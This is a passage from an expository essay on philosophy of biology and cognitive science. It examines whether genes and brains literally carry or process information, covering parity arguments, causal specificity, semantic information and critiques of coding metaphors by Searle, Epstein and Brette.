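The philosopher Paul Griffiths, in *Genetic Information: A Metaphor in Search of a Theory* (2001), generalises this into a parity thesis, which holds that any defensible definition of information in development applies to other causes as well as to genes. For natural information, he argues that a source and the conditions of its channel can change places, because the source is whichever cause is varied while the other is held fixed. Television stations used to broadcast a fixed test card so that an engineer could learn about the set from the picture. Similarly, the temperature of a crocodile's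 nest determines the sex of the young, so if a biologist incubates eggs with the same DNA at different temperatures, the sex of the hatchlings gives her information about the nest and none about the genes.

Griffiths thinks that describing genes as instructions, and everything else as material, does harm. People who think this way tend to conclude that a genetic trait will be hard to change, yet doctors treat some genetic diseases with drugs or diet.

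### Natural selection as the coder

Maynard Smith narrowed the definition of information to exclude cases like malnutrition making a baby small. He argued that in biology, A carries information about B only if A has its form *because* it carries that information. A dark cloud and a weather forecast may both indicate rain, but only the forecast has its form because it indicates rain. A DNA sequence meets this condition because natural selection preserved it for its effects. Malnutrition does not, because its effect on babies' size is not why it exists.

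He compared natural selection to a way of writing programs. An engineer wants a program to play a board game in which four geese try to trap a fox. She generates random strings of digits that set how much weight the program gives to rules such as "keep in line", lets each string play, and copies the winners with small random changes. She may end up with a string that always wins, though nobody wrote it. If she had written the same string herself, people would say that it contained instructions, and nobody could tell the two strings apart by examining them. This argument applies the function-based account of content to genes.

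Maynard Smith also held that information requires a receiver that has evolved to respond to it. When researchers activated a mouse gene called *eyeless* in the developing leg of a fruit fly, the leg grew a fly's eye. He interpreted the gene's signal as "make an eye here", which works because the fly's own eye-building genes have evolved to respond to it. An enzyme that digests sugar has no such receiver, because sugar has not evolved to respond to anything. Maynard Smith concluded that genes and the proteins that regulate them carry information, but enzymes do not.

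Griffiths replied that natural selection has shaped much that parents pass on besides genes. Cells attach chemical tags called methyl groups to DNA, and these tags block the use of the genes they cover. Cells copy the tags when they divide, and some pass from parent to offspring. Some parasitic finches lay their eggs in the nests of whichever species raised them. Their memory of the host has a function and an evolved receiver, but it is not a DNA sequence. These examples show that genes are not the only carriers of developmental information. Maynard Smith could accept this without changing his definition.

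Another, more fundamental objection from Griffiths is that CCC codes for proline even in a stretch of DNA that has never had a function, or where a biotechnologist has inserted it mistakenly thinking that it codes for leucine. Biologists find out what a codon codes for by seeing what cells do with it. Maynard Smith could reply that the cell's machinery evolved to maintain this pairing, but the history of the particular piece of DNA would still be irrelevant to what it codes for. So the clearest example of coding in biology does not fit his definition well.

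*The transmission sense of information* (2008) tries to combine natural selection with Shannon's information theory by proposing that an object conveys information if its function is to reduce an observer's uncertainty through its sequence. This definition covers DNA and excludes malnutrition, but it may also cover the pattern of methyl tags along a chromosome, which is arguably a sequence too.

### How far the code reaches

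The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith would restrict coding to the step where it clearly applies, the ordering of amino acids in a protein, so on his view genes do not code for wings, eyes or behaviour. In a comment on Maynard Smith's paper, Godfrey-Smith (2000) argued that genes seem specially symbolic only because Maynard Smith compared their distant effects, which depend on many other causes, with the immediate effects of everything else. The immediate effects of DNA follow from chemistry as strictly as those of anything else.

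Godfrey-Smith also imagined a world in which proteins serve directly as templates for new proteins, with small connecting molecules that match each amino acid to another of the same kind. Such a world could have heredity and complex organisms but no code, because nothing would translate one kind of molecule into another. Coding therefore seems to be one way of making proteins, and life might have done without it.

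The restriction fits what happens after a cell has made a protein. The chain folds according to physical laws that no gene specifies. Muscle cells and nerve cells also contain the same genes, so the sequence alone cannot explain why they differ. Griffiths largely agrees, accepting the code and little else. He warns against the "very bad" argument that, because there is a genetic code and biologists speak of genes sending signals, those signals must be information written in the code. The *eyeless* gene contains a coded recipe for a protein, but no codon stands for "make an eye here". Calling that a signal needs a separate defence, such as Maynard Smith's evolved receiver.

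### Measuring control

Another way to defend the special place of DNA is to say that it controls its effects more finely than other causes do, as a dimmer controls a lamp more finely than a switch. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this idea into a number:

specificity of C for E = H(E) − H(E | C set by intervention)

The specificity of a cause is the mutual information between the cause and its effect when an experimenter sets the cause. Observing the two is not enough to measure it. Suppose a harmless stretch of DNA lies beside a disease gene and people usually inherit both. The harmless stretch carries mutual information about the disease, but altering it would not affect the disease, so its specificity is zero.

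Suppose a gene has eight versions, each producing a different protein, and an enzyme needed for copying the gene either works or doesn't. Whichever of these the experimenter varies, all its settings are equally likely.

| What the experimenter varies | What stays fixed | Possible results | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version of the gene | The enzyme works | Eight proteins | 3 bits |
| Whether the enzyme works | One version of the gene | One protein or none | 1 bit |
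| The version of the gene | The enzyme does not work | No protein | 0 bits |

The gene gives finer control than the enzyme, but the last row shows that this depends on the enzyme. It also depends on which versions of the gene occur in the cells under study. If all the cells have the same version, the gene's specificity is zero, because it causes no differences between them.

Griffiths and colleagues applied the measure to splicing, in which a cell cuts pieces out of an RNA copy and joins up the rest. A fruit fly can make 38,016 proteins from one gene, DSCAM, by cutting in different places. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* reports their results, which they calculated by treating all the variants as equally likely.

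| What they compared | DNA | Splicing |
|---|---|---|
| DSCAM in the neurons of a fly's brain | 0 bits | 15.2 bits |
| The two human counterparts of DSCAM | 1 bit | 1.6 bits |
| About 100 vertebrate genes for proteins that bind cells together | 6.6 bits | 7.2 bits |

Weber defends DNA by counting variation that could easily have occurred as well as variation that did. Two changes of amino acid in a protein 333 amino acids long could arise within a few generations:

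log₂ (333 × 332 / 2 × 20²) ≈ 24.4 bits

He argues that splicing has no comparable reserve of possible variants. The splicing enzymes recognise particular signals in the RNA, so different enzymes would probably fail to splice this RNA at all rather than produce new variants.

Weber's comparison depends on how many changes he allows. With one change instead of two, the same calculation gives 12.7 bits, which is less than the figure for splicing in the fly. (DSCAM is about six times as long as the protein in his example, so one change there would give about 15.3 bits, nearly equal to splicing.) DNA does have far more potential variation over longer periods, as Weber says, but splicing explains why two neurons in the same fly make different proteins, because their DNA is the same. The measure gives an objective answer once the question is fixed, but it does not single out DNA as the special cause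 for every question.

Specificity also isn't a measure of meaning. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott 2017) discusses cases in which a simple switch, such as the presence of one protein, triggers the development of a whole body part. If *eyeless* is such a switch, with only "on" and "off", its specificity can't exceed 1 bit, even though it is Maynard Smith's best example of a gene that sends a message.

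### Does a genome represent an organism?

Some biologists claim that genes encode much more than proteins. Sydney Brenner, a founder of molecular biology, wrote in 2012 that the gene is "a symbolic representation of the organism" and that this is a fundamental feature of life. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quote him in support of an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who designed a machine that reproduces by following a description of itself to build a new machine and then copying the description into it.

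In *Self-reproduction as an emerging dynamical property* (2026), the neuroscientist Romain Brette criticises the idea that the genome represents the organism. The title suggests that reproduction instead arises from how the whole system changes over time. In a book published the same year, he argues more generally that biologists should not think of organisms as engineered. Engineers use knowledge to build things to a plan, and Darwin's theory explains how organisms came about without one.

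*A framework for parsing heritable information* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that reproduction divides into parts as neatly as von Neumann's machine does. A cell can copy its genome only because its molecules are already arranged in a certain way. This arrangement changes as the cell prepares to divide and recurs in the next generation of cells, so the cell passes on a cycle of activity along with its DNA. For example, a cell enlarges a membrane by inserting new proteins into it, and, as Griffiths notes, it cannot build a membrane from its genes without one to start from.

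This is a strong case against Brenner's claim, but Maynard Smith had already given up part of that claim. He tried to calculate how many bits it takes to specify an adult body by treating the body as a picture made of dots. He abandoned the method because counting dots can greatly overstate the information needed. A picture of a circle may have thousands of dots, but a simple physical process can produce a circle once a few quantities are set. He concluded that a genome is a recipe, not a blueprint. A recipe contains instructions, which are neither true nor false. If a drug such as thalidomide stunts a baby's limbs, something has gone wrong, but the genome does not contain a false statement about the baby. Since a representation must be able to be wrong, the genome is at most a set of instructions, and the clearest of them concern proteins.

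### Scrambling the link with the surroundings

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information without relying on natural selection, so that the definition could apply to the first cells, robots or something from another planet. It counts a correlation between a system and its surroundings as meaningful if the system needs that correlation to continue existing. The paper's procedure has five steps.

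1. Divide the world into a system and its surroundings, and choose a length of time.
2. Choose a measure of how well the system persists, which they call viability. They use low entropy in the system's possible states, because only a tiny share of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. The probability of survival is another option.
3. Work out the system's viability at the end of that time if nothing interferes.
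4. Scramble the correlation between the system and its surroundings, leave everything else alone, and work out the viability again. The difference is the value of the information.
5. Try milder scramblings that merge only some conditions in the surroundings. Find the one that removes the most mutual information without changing viability. Whatever mutual information remains is semantic information, and the rest is meaningless.

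If someone swapped rocks between fields, the rocks would last just as long, so their correlations with their fields have almost no value. Birds that store food would fare much worse if someone moved them to random forests, because they could not find their stores.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example has five places in a row, with food equally likely to be in any of them. A simulated forager starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can eat anything within one place of itself, so it gains nothing from distinguishing the three middle places. Merging them leaves three possibilities with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, whose entropy is 1.37 bits. Only these bits are meaningful, because the other 0.95 don't help the forager survive. Rathkopf's animal, which treated dusk and darkness alike, lost half a bit for a similar reason, though survival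 was not the test in that case.

### A swimming cell and a guard bee

A bacterium that swims towards food gathers information as it goes, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the information it gathers along the way, not the information it has at the start. Suppose that food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, that the cell always senses which, and that it has a 90% chance of surviving if it swims the right way and 30% if it swims the wrong way. With its sensing scrambled, it would go the right way half the time and survive 60% of the time, so the information adds 30 percentage points to its chance of survival.

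The result depends on the setting. In a broth with food everywhere, scrambling would not harm the cell. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) found that moderate scrambling had almost no effect on simulated foragers, but that beyond a threshold, each further loss of information shortened their lives.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider a mutant that senses food and swims away from it. With the figures above, it survives 30% of the time, and scrambling would raise this to 60%, so its information has a value of −30 points. They regard such cases as misrepresentation. That seems wrong, because the mutant's internal state tracks the food perfectly, but it responds to the food in the wrong way. A normal cell that mistakes the direction once is a better example of error. Their measure for single occasions can be negative when a state occurs in unusual circumstances.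 A negative value means the state is misleading, as Skyrms's signals can be, but it doesn't give the state false content.

Information that helps others is harder to fit into a definition based on survival. Tree rings are an easy case. They help a scientist date a drought, but scrambling their correlation with past weather would not shorten the tree's life, so they contain no semantic information for the tree. A guard honeybee that detects a bear, however, stings it and dies as a result. She would live longer if her nervous system no longer tracked bears, so her information about bears has a negative value, like the mutant's. Yet she is doing what evolution shaped guard bees to do, and under a function-based account her state easily counts as a signal of danger.

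The obvious fix is to treat the colony as the system, since scrambling the guards' information would endanger the hive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account permits this because it lets the scientist choose the system, the length of time and the measure of viability. They suggest that one might make some of these choices objectively by looking for the boundaries and periods that give the most semantic information. Until someone does, the same state in the same bee is harmful or valuable depending on whether the scientist treats the bee or the colony as the system.

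The measure excludes tree rings and rocks, but it may include the car factory. If the factory's orders for parts no longer matched its stock, it would soon close, so on a suitable choice of system it has semantic information too. The measure can also be too narrow for human cognition. The shopper's memory of her list is a standard case of information processing, but scrambling whether she remembers eggs would hardly affect how long she lives. Carlo Rovelli's *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016) widens the definition to include correlations that help a system acquire useful information later. That would cover a child's curiosity or a reader's knowledge of the alphabet, but it is less clear that it would cover the shopper's memory of eggs.

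## The arguments that information processing is a metaphor

Griffiths called genetic information a metaphor in search of a theory, and several philosophers and scientists say something similar about information in the brain. If they are right, psychologists who explain cognition as information processing are only comparing minds with telegraphs or computers. But scientists use such comparisons in several ways, and some of these uses are compatible with cognition actually being information processing.

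### Decoration, guide, model or fact

A teacher who tells her class that the brain is a busy telephone exchange may just want their attention. The metaphor is decorative, because she could say the same thing in plain words.

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Boyd pointed out that scientists can't always replace a metaphor with a literal description. Psychologists who called memory a store had no such description. But the metaphor raised questions they could study, such as how much the store holds, how long an item stays in it, and whether a forgotten item is gone or only hard to find. Boyd called such metaphors theory-constitutive. They guide research by suggesting that two things are alike in important ways before anyone knows exactly which ways. He counted talk of thought as information processing among them.

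An idealised model is a description that scientists know to be inexact but use because it is accurate enough for some purpose. Rahnev, in *The Bayesian brain*, distinguishes such models from literal claims. The "Bayesian brain" is the idea that the brain combines what it expects with what it senses according to Bayes' theorem, the rule that gave a 16% probability of fire when the caretaker's alarm sounded. On the "as if" view, people behave roughly as they would if their brains did this calculation, whereas on the realist view, the brain really contains the probabilities and combines them. A caretaker who has learned to sniff for smoke before getting dressed may do what the theorem recommends, although nothing in his brain stands for 16%. Rahnev points out that other methods can perform as well as Bayes' theorem, so good performance does not prove the realist view.

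People can easily switch between these readings. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, accuses supporters of the Bayesian brain theory of retreating to metaphor when critics ask about mechanisms, and of citing mechanisms when critics call the theory vague. People who say that the brain processes information can do the same, which would make their claim impossible to refute.

A claim can be literally true even if its vocabulary came from engineering. People built pumps before they understood hearts, but the heart is a pump, because a pump is anything that drives a fluid along. Whether cognition is literally information processing therefore depends on what "information" means and whether brains meet that definition, not on the word's origin in telegraphy.

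### What scientists say the brain is

Bolt and Uddin (2025), in *The Brain is…*, searched about five million biomedical articles and abstracts for phrases of the form "the brain is a …" or "the brain is the …". They found about 4,400, in 897 journals. They then used software to group the phrases by meaning, which gave 20 coherent groups. These were the largest:

| The brain is … | Number of phrases |
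|---|---|
| an energy-demanding organ | 461 |
| a complex, dynamic system | 301 |
| a complex network | 277 |
| a heterogeneous organ | 257 |
| a control system | 160 |

"Computer" and "information processor" were not among the top five. They appeared mostly in psychology and human neuroscience journals, while biochemists were more likely to call the brain rich in fat or cholesterol. Bolt and Uddin ran the same search for the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys, pancreas and stomach. Scientists call nearly all of these organs "complex" or "dynamic" too, but they call only the brain an "information processor", a "prediction machine" or a "control system".

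Among phrases from sections with standard titles, 54% came from introductions, 22% from discussions and 16% from abstracts. Bolt and Uddin conclude that scientists use these statements to lead up to more specific hypotheses or to justify a method, not as propositions to test. For example, calling the brain an information processor prepares the reader for an analysis that uses information theory.

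This is good evidence about a slogan, but weaker evidence about the information-processing thesis. The search could not find sentences such as "this neuron carries 78 bits per second about movement", which belong in results sections and which experiments can refute. It also could not show what the writers meant. A neuroscientist may use "information processor" as decoration in her first paragraph and then measure mutual information in the literal sense later in the same paper.

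### Searle and the mapmaker

The philosopher John Searle is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for matching Chinese symbols so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In 1990, in a lecture called "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?", he made a different argument, which bears more directly on information:

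1. Some facts about a thing, such as its mass, hold whatever anyone thinks. Others, such as its being a chair, hold only because people use it or regard it in a certain way.
2. Being a symbol, or being information about something, is a fact of the observer-relative kind. Physics does not make a voltage into a 1.
3. Nobody inside the brain uses its states as symbols or reads them as information.
4. The brain itself therefore does no information processing. Scientists merely describe it that way from outside.

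Searle accepted that people have thoughts about things. Someone who sees a car coming towards her has a particular visual experience, and her neurons cause it. A computer model of her visual system might print "car approaching", but those words would be information only for whoever read them. Searle thought that people who describe cognition as information processing confuse her experience with the printout.

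In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend the second step with an example from computer hardware. A simple electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The function it computes depends on which voltage stands for "true".

| Inputs | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
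| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

With the first labelling, the output is true only if both inputs are true, so the gate computes "and". With the second, the output is true if at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or". Bishop and Nasuto conclude that computation is always a description that someone applies to a physical system. They agree with Alexander Lerchner, who argued earlier in 2026 that a computation requires a "mapmaker" to decide which physical states count as which symbols. In their view, treating the computation as part of the physical process confuses a description with the thing it describes.

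The example works for computation, or at least for the names of logical operations, but not for information. If the four pairs of inputs are equally likely, the output carries 0.81 bits of mutual information about them under both labellings, because a correlation between voltages doesn't depend on what anybody calls them. Searle's second step is therefore false of natural information, and of Shannon information once the range of conditions is fixed.

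For stronger senses of information, the usual reply appeals to what a mechanism does and what it is for. Suppose the gate controls a bank vault. Each of two managers can put 5 volts on one input by turning a key, and the lock opens when the output reaches 5 volts. The vault then opens only when both managers turn their keys, however an engineer labels the voltages. Philosophers such as Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski use such facts about mechanisms to identify computations. In a brain, natural selection, rather than a bank, gives the mechanism its purpose.

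Bishop and Nasuto answer that natural selection preserves mechanisms that help an organism to survive, but does not determine which computation a mechanism performs. An evolved gate would still allow both readings in the table. But they accept that we can say what an evolved mechanism contributes to survival without an outside interpreter. The thesis requires little more than this if "information" means a correlation that some mechanism has the function of exploiting. The H1 neuron helps the fly to steer whether an observer describes the cell's work as "and", "or" or neither.

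They also describe a chess program that could just as well control a strip of coloured lights in an art gallery. In their view, only the way people use the program determines what it is doing. That may be true of a program, which its users can connect to anything. But H1 is already connected to the cells that turn the fly, and nobody decided how to use its output.

Searle would have rejected this reply because he held that functions are observer-relative as well. The heart does pump blood, but he argued that saying it is *for* pumping blood adds our own view that survival is good. On the accounts of function described earlier, though, the statement means that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which is a claim about history. A tapeworm's hooks have a function in this sense, even though hardly anyone thinks it good that they work. Searle's objection therefore seems to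 fail against functions of this kind, although, as in the frog example, a history of selection may not settle exactly what a state is about.

Hilary Putnam, who did much to popularize the computational theory of mind before turning against it, made a more extreme argument in 1988. He argued that, over a limited time, one can interpret any physical system as carrying out any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of different states, which an observer could pair with the steps by which Turing's machine adds 2 and 3. Bishop uses this argument against the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, since rocks would then be conscious.

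The standard reply is that the pairing covers only what actually happened. Given 3 and 4, the machine would have produced 7, but nothing about the rock corresponds to being given different numbers. This reply shows that a real computer differs from a rock, but not that computation produces consciousness, which Bishop and Nasuto mainly want to deny. They think consciousness depends on metabolism, through which a living thing maintains itself and so has something at stake, and they leave open whether an artificial system could have this too.

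If Searle's argument fully succeeded, it would refute the claim that unconscious processes in the brain manipulate symbols or states with content. Psychologists could still describe the brain this way, but only as a metaphor, as when people say that water "wants" to run downhill. The argument would not affect any measurement of information in bits.

### Bennett and Hacker on brains and persons

A person eats lunch, but her stomach doesn't. It would also be odd to say that her brain goes for a walk. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that neuroscientists constantly make mistakes of this kind when they write that the brain believes, decides or interprets. They called it the mereological fallacy, from the study of parts and wholes. Rathkopf sets out how the argument applies to information:

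1. Only persons can sensibly be described in the language of agents, which includes words such as "perceive" and "think".
2. To say that something processes information is to use the language of agents.
3. Neurons are not persons.
4. It therefore makes no sense to say that neurons process information.

Most philosophers of mind now reject the first step. Rathkopf replaces it with a weaker condition, that a signal has meaning only if some interest justifies the response to it. People clearly have interests, but bacteria also have them in an evolutionary sense. Some bacteria release a signalling molecule when they detect enough of their own kind nearby, and their neighbours may respond by joining them in a film that sticks to a surface. The response is justified because it helps the bacteria stay near food. So we can say that the molecule has a meaning without supposing that a bacterium is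 a person.

This reply does not work for neurons, however. Most neurons never divide, so they leave no descendants for natural selection to act on, and Rathkopf doubts that they have interests of their own. One can therefore reject what Bennett and Hacker say about persons and still agree that a single neuron sends no meaningful messages. One could argue that a neuron serves the interests of the whole animal, as a heart does, but the meaning of its signal would then depend on what the signal does for the animal, which Cao pointed out is usually very little.

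Daniel Dennett would decide such cases by asking whether describing part of the brain as having content improves predictions. He thinks it may for a region that specialises in faces, but not, as far as anyone now knows, for the complicated details of single neurons. He therefore draws the boundary on practical grounds, whereas Bennett and Hacker wanted to draw it by a rule of language.

Their second step looks weaker than the first. Some words apply only to a whole, while others also apply to its parts. A person's stomach doesn't eat lunch, but her leg weighs something, just as she does. "Processes information" is like "eats" if it means taking in a message and understanding it. If it means responding to one thing in a way that depends on another, it is more like "weighs", and a neuron can do it as literally as a person can.

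Even if Bennett and Hacker were right that only persons process information, the thesis would be literally true of persons. Their objection would instead affect the method of explaining a person's abilities by breaking them down into steps. When a shopper searches her memory for eggs, the psychologist explains this with steps that fetch, compare and decide, none of which is a person. The psychologist would have to reword the steps, saying, for instance, that one state changes when two others match. Palmer and Kimchi's loop would work as well in those words, so the explanation would mostly lose vocabulary.

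### Epstein's dollar bill

In May 2016 the psychologist Robert Epstein published an essay, "The Empty Brain", which claimed that "your brain does not process information". In his view, babies are born with senses, reflexes and ways of learning, but not with data, rules or programs, and they never acquire them. He argued that experience changes the brain so that a person can do something new, but does not store anything in it.

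Epstein asks a student to draw a dollar bill on a blackboard in as much detail as she can, covers the drawing, and has her draw the bill again with a real one in front of her. The second drawing is far better. Epstein argues that she had seen dollar bills thousands of times, so if her brain had stored a copy, she could have consulted it and drawn the bill accurately the first time. He concludes that she had no stored image, and that imagining a bill is a faint repetition of seeing one.

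The drawings refute the idea that memory is like a photograph album. But the student's first drawing is recognisably a dollar bill, and someone who had never seen one could not have produced it. Something in her must therefore depend on the bills she has seen, and this is natural information about them, even if there isn't much of it. A computer can also store only a rough description of a picture and draw a poor version from that.

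Epstein makes a similar claim about poems and songs, but it is less convincing there. If two students learn different sonnets and recite them the next day without the text, their brains must differ in some way that determines which words each one says. Epstein accepts that learning changes the brain in an orderly way, but he doesn't call that change stored information, as his opponents do. The two descriptions differ only if "stored" means that the brain contains a copy which it later looks up.

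Epstein also argued that the thesis rests on bad logic. As he reconstructs the reasoning, computers can behave intelligently and computers process information, so everything that behaves intelligently must process information. This is invalid, like arguing that whatever flies must have engines because aeroplanes do. But few of the results described so far rely on it. Hyman, for example, derived his prediction of how fast people would respond to lights from entropy, not from a comparison with computers, and then tested it.

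David Krakauer, a complex systems theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered Epstein in Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016). He complained of "M3 mayhem", the confusion of mathematics, mathematical models and metaphors. He said that Epstein treats "computation" and "information processing" as the same thing, but that Turing gave computation a precise meaning and information has a different one, the reduction of uncertainty. Krakauer argued that people can measure this reduction and use it to build things such as the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical pulses and delivers them to the auditory nerve. He took the implant's success to show that information in the brain is not a metaphor.

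Krakauer is right that Epstein attacks one kind of computer, the kind that stores copies and retrieves them on command. But the implant supports less than Krakauer claims. It shows that patterns of pulses in a nerve can carry differences between sounds that the listener can use. Hardly anyone denies this about sensory nerves, and it does not follow that remembering a sonnet or choosing a career is the same kind of process. Krakauer also calls information the negative of thermodynamic entropy, which introduces another concept, the physical disorder of matter, that the accounts of the lantern code and Hick's lamps did not require.

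Epstein also argues from history. People once compared the mind to water pipes or clockwork, and in the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz compared the nervous system to a telegraph. Epstein expects the computer comparison to be abandoned as these were. Krakauer admits that scientists tend to project their latest technology onto the brain. But a comparison can go out of fashion after scientists have learned which parts of it are true. Nerves do send electrical signals over distances, as telegraphs do, and Helmholtz himself measured how fast those signals travel.

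If Epstein is right, theories that the brain stores exact copies are wrong. Many psychologists had already abandoned such theories because recall so often changes what is remembered. He also cited fielders who catch a ball without calculating where the ball will land, but the experiments described earlier show that people sometimes do rely on prediction.

### Brette on neural codes

The neuroscientist Brette made the most detailed case against the metaphor in his 2018 paper *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, which drew more than two dozen commentaries. He criticized the common statement that neurons "encode" features of the world, such as the slant of a line or the position of a sound. He argued that such codes depend on the details of the experiment, inform only someone who already knows what they refer to, and misdescribe how spikes cause things to happen.

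A made-up example shows the dependence on the experiment. Suppose a neuron responds to bars on a screen as follows, and all four cases are equally common.

| | Vertical bar | Slanting bar |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 20 spikes | 10 spikes |
| Faint | 10 spikes | 5 spikes |

If an experimenter shows only bright bars, she can tell the slant from the number of spikes without error, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. She may report that ten spikes encode a slanting bar. If she also shows faint bars, half of all presentations produce ten spikes, and she can't tell the slant from that count. The mutual information falls to half a bit. The neuron hasn't changed, but the "code" worked only because she knew that every bar was bright.

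A second neuron that responded only to brightness would restore the missing half bit for any receiver connected to both neurons. The objection is therefore strong against claims about what a single neuron encodes, but much weaker against claims about groups of neurons. It resembles Dretske's problem with background conditions, and neuroscientists can partly address it by varying those conditions.

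Brette's *Neural coding* (2019), his reply to the commentaries, takes a real example from research on how mammals locate sounds. A high-pitched sound from the left is louder in the left ear than in the right. For decades researchers believed that neurons in a part of the brainstem called the lateral superior olive encode this difference, because their firing rates rise or fall with it. The standard account was that these cells subtract the loudness at one ear from the loudness at the other. A few researchers noticed that the cells also respond to differences in the sound's time of arrival, to its overall loudness and to its mix of frequencies. In 2018 Tom Franken and colleagues found that earlier experimenters had mostly recorded from the wrong cells and missed the neurons that send signals on to other areas, which fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side.

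Brette blames the coding metaphor, arguing that people stopped looking because the subtraction account was so neat. That is plausible, but the case is also evidence against treating coding claims as mere figures of speech, because Franken and colleagues could show by recording that this one was wrong.

Brette's commentators disagreed about how much harm the metaphor does. Justin Garson pointed out that Edgar Adrian used it in the early twentieth century when he discovered that sensory neurons fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger. Garson doubts that Adrian could have asked the question without it. Brette replies that meteorologists study how air pressure relates to rain without saying that pressure encodes rain, and he thinks the metaphor misled Adrian into believing that only the rate of firing matters. Both can be right, since the metaphor may have helped Adrian make his discovery and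 also led him to overlook other features of firing.

### Who knows what the code means?

Heart cells fire faster when a person runs faster, but nobody says that they encode running speed. Two commentators, Simon Schultz and Giuseppe Gava, said that treating them as a code for speed would not be a reasonable analysis, and Brette asked them what makes an analysis reasonable. On accounts that include a receiver, the answer is that the correlation is real, but the cells fire to pump blood, and nothing in the body needs to have the function of using their firing rate to measure running speed.

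His objection about known meanings also applies to receivers. The watcher who sees two lanterns can act on them because he already knows about lanterns, troops and the agreement that links them. Two other commentators, Robert Mirski and Mark Bickhard, argued that every code needs an interpreter with such knowledge. If the brain is full of codes, something in it must already know what they refer to, but the codes were meant to explain that knowledge.

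Brette uses sensory adaptation to illustrate the difficulty. Many sensory neurons fire quickly when a stimulus begins and then slow down, even if the stimulus stays the same. Researchers sometimes explain this as a way of transmitting more Shannon information. But adaptation also means that the same firing rate corresponds to different stimuli at different times. An experimenter who knows how the cell has adapted can allow for this. Brette says it is unjustified to assume that the rest of the brain can too, since it has no other access to the stimulus.

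He is right to ask for that kind of evidence, but the regress is avoidable. It could arise only if using a signal meant translating it back into the thing it stands for, and then having something look at the translation. In the signalling game with urns, the receiver learns to guard the road after one lantern because doing so has worked before, and it doesn't need to know what a lantern stands for.

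De-Wit and colleagues asked neuroscientists to find out what the brain, as opposed to the experimenter, can decode. Brette objects even to this, because decoding a message means recovering its original form, as in turning Morse code back into English. The brain turns spikes into further activity and eventually into movement, not back into bars or sounds. This seems correct, and it makes "decode" a metaphor when applied to brains. But de-Wit and colleagues could ask their question without the word, by asking which differences in one area change what another area does.

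Brette accepts that animals represent things. A cat can turn its eyes toward the source of a click that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, after the sound has ended. He doubts that a theory based only on continuous feedback can explain this. He proposes that a representation is a process that prepares the animal for what may happen next, rather than an inner form that something else reads. This is close to Millikan's view that a state's meaning lies in its use.

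Brette returns to "as if" claims because of the same concern. Randy Gallistel argued that an animal that steers by the sun must subtract the sun's compass direction from the direction it wants to go. To fly due east, at 90 degrees, when the sun is at 150 degrees, it must keep the sun 60 degrees to its right. Brette accepts that the animal behaves this way, but denies that behaviour alone shows that its brain subtracts encoded angles. A sailor could get the same result by turning one cardboard dial on top of another. Recordings from the animal's neurons might show which kind of mechanism it has. Until they do, calling the subtraction an established fact about the brain confuses a model with a literal claim.

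### Gears, parking spaces and causes

Brette's remaining objection is that spikes are not messages. A message goes from a sender to a receiver and can wait until somebody reads it. A spike is a brief event that immediately affects other cells, which affect the first cell in turn. Meanwhile, the animal's movements change what it senses next. Brette compares the coding view to a bureaucracy in which each official fills in a form and passes it up the chain of command.

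Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply that he misdescribes what coding claims imply about causes, and that scientists can legitimately explain a system by studying its parts separately. They argue that one-way relations between each pair of elements can still form a loop in the system as a whole.

Brette answers with the example of three gearwheels. Any two will turn if their teeth mesh, but if all three touch one another in a triangle, none can move, and studying them two at a time would never reveal why. The example may help his opponents more than it helps him. Meshed gears turn in opposite directions, so if the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise, and the third would have to turn both ways at once. This explanation combines a fact about each pair with the way the pairs are arranged, so taking a system apart to explain it fails only if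 one ignores how the parts fit together.

His other example concerns experiments that intervene on one part of a system. An office has twelve employees and ten parking spaces. Any one employee who starts coming earlier will find a space. The boss sees this and tells everyone to come earlier, but two people will still have nowhere to park. The experiment correctly showed that coming earlier helps one employee, but the boss wrongly concluded that it would work for the whole office.

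Something similar happened with the mice that reported touches on their whiskers. Silencing the touch cortex on one side gave a misleading result, which silencing both sides corrected. The boss could likewise have found out the truth by asking everyone to arrive early. Brette's warning is sound, but it is a reason to do more experiments on the parts in combination and does not rule out explanations in terms of signals.

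Brette allows the metaphor a limited use. Light has to affect the eye's cells before an animal can respond to it, and everything the eye passes on has to fit through the optic nerve. He accepts that scientists can treat these as communication problems and apply Shannon's theory to them, but he denies that perception and thought as a whole are a case of the world communicating with the brain. If all three of his objections succeed, they refute theories in which neurons hold labelled values that other neurons read. They do not refute the claim that neural activity varies with the surroundings in ways that guide behaviour, because his own alternative relies on it.

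### The brain as a programmable machine

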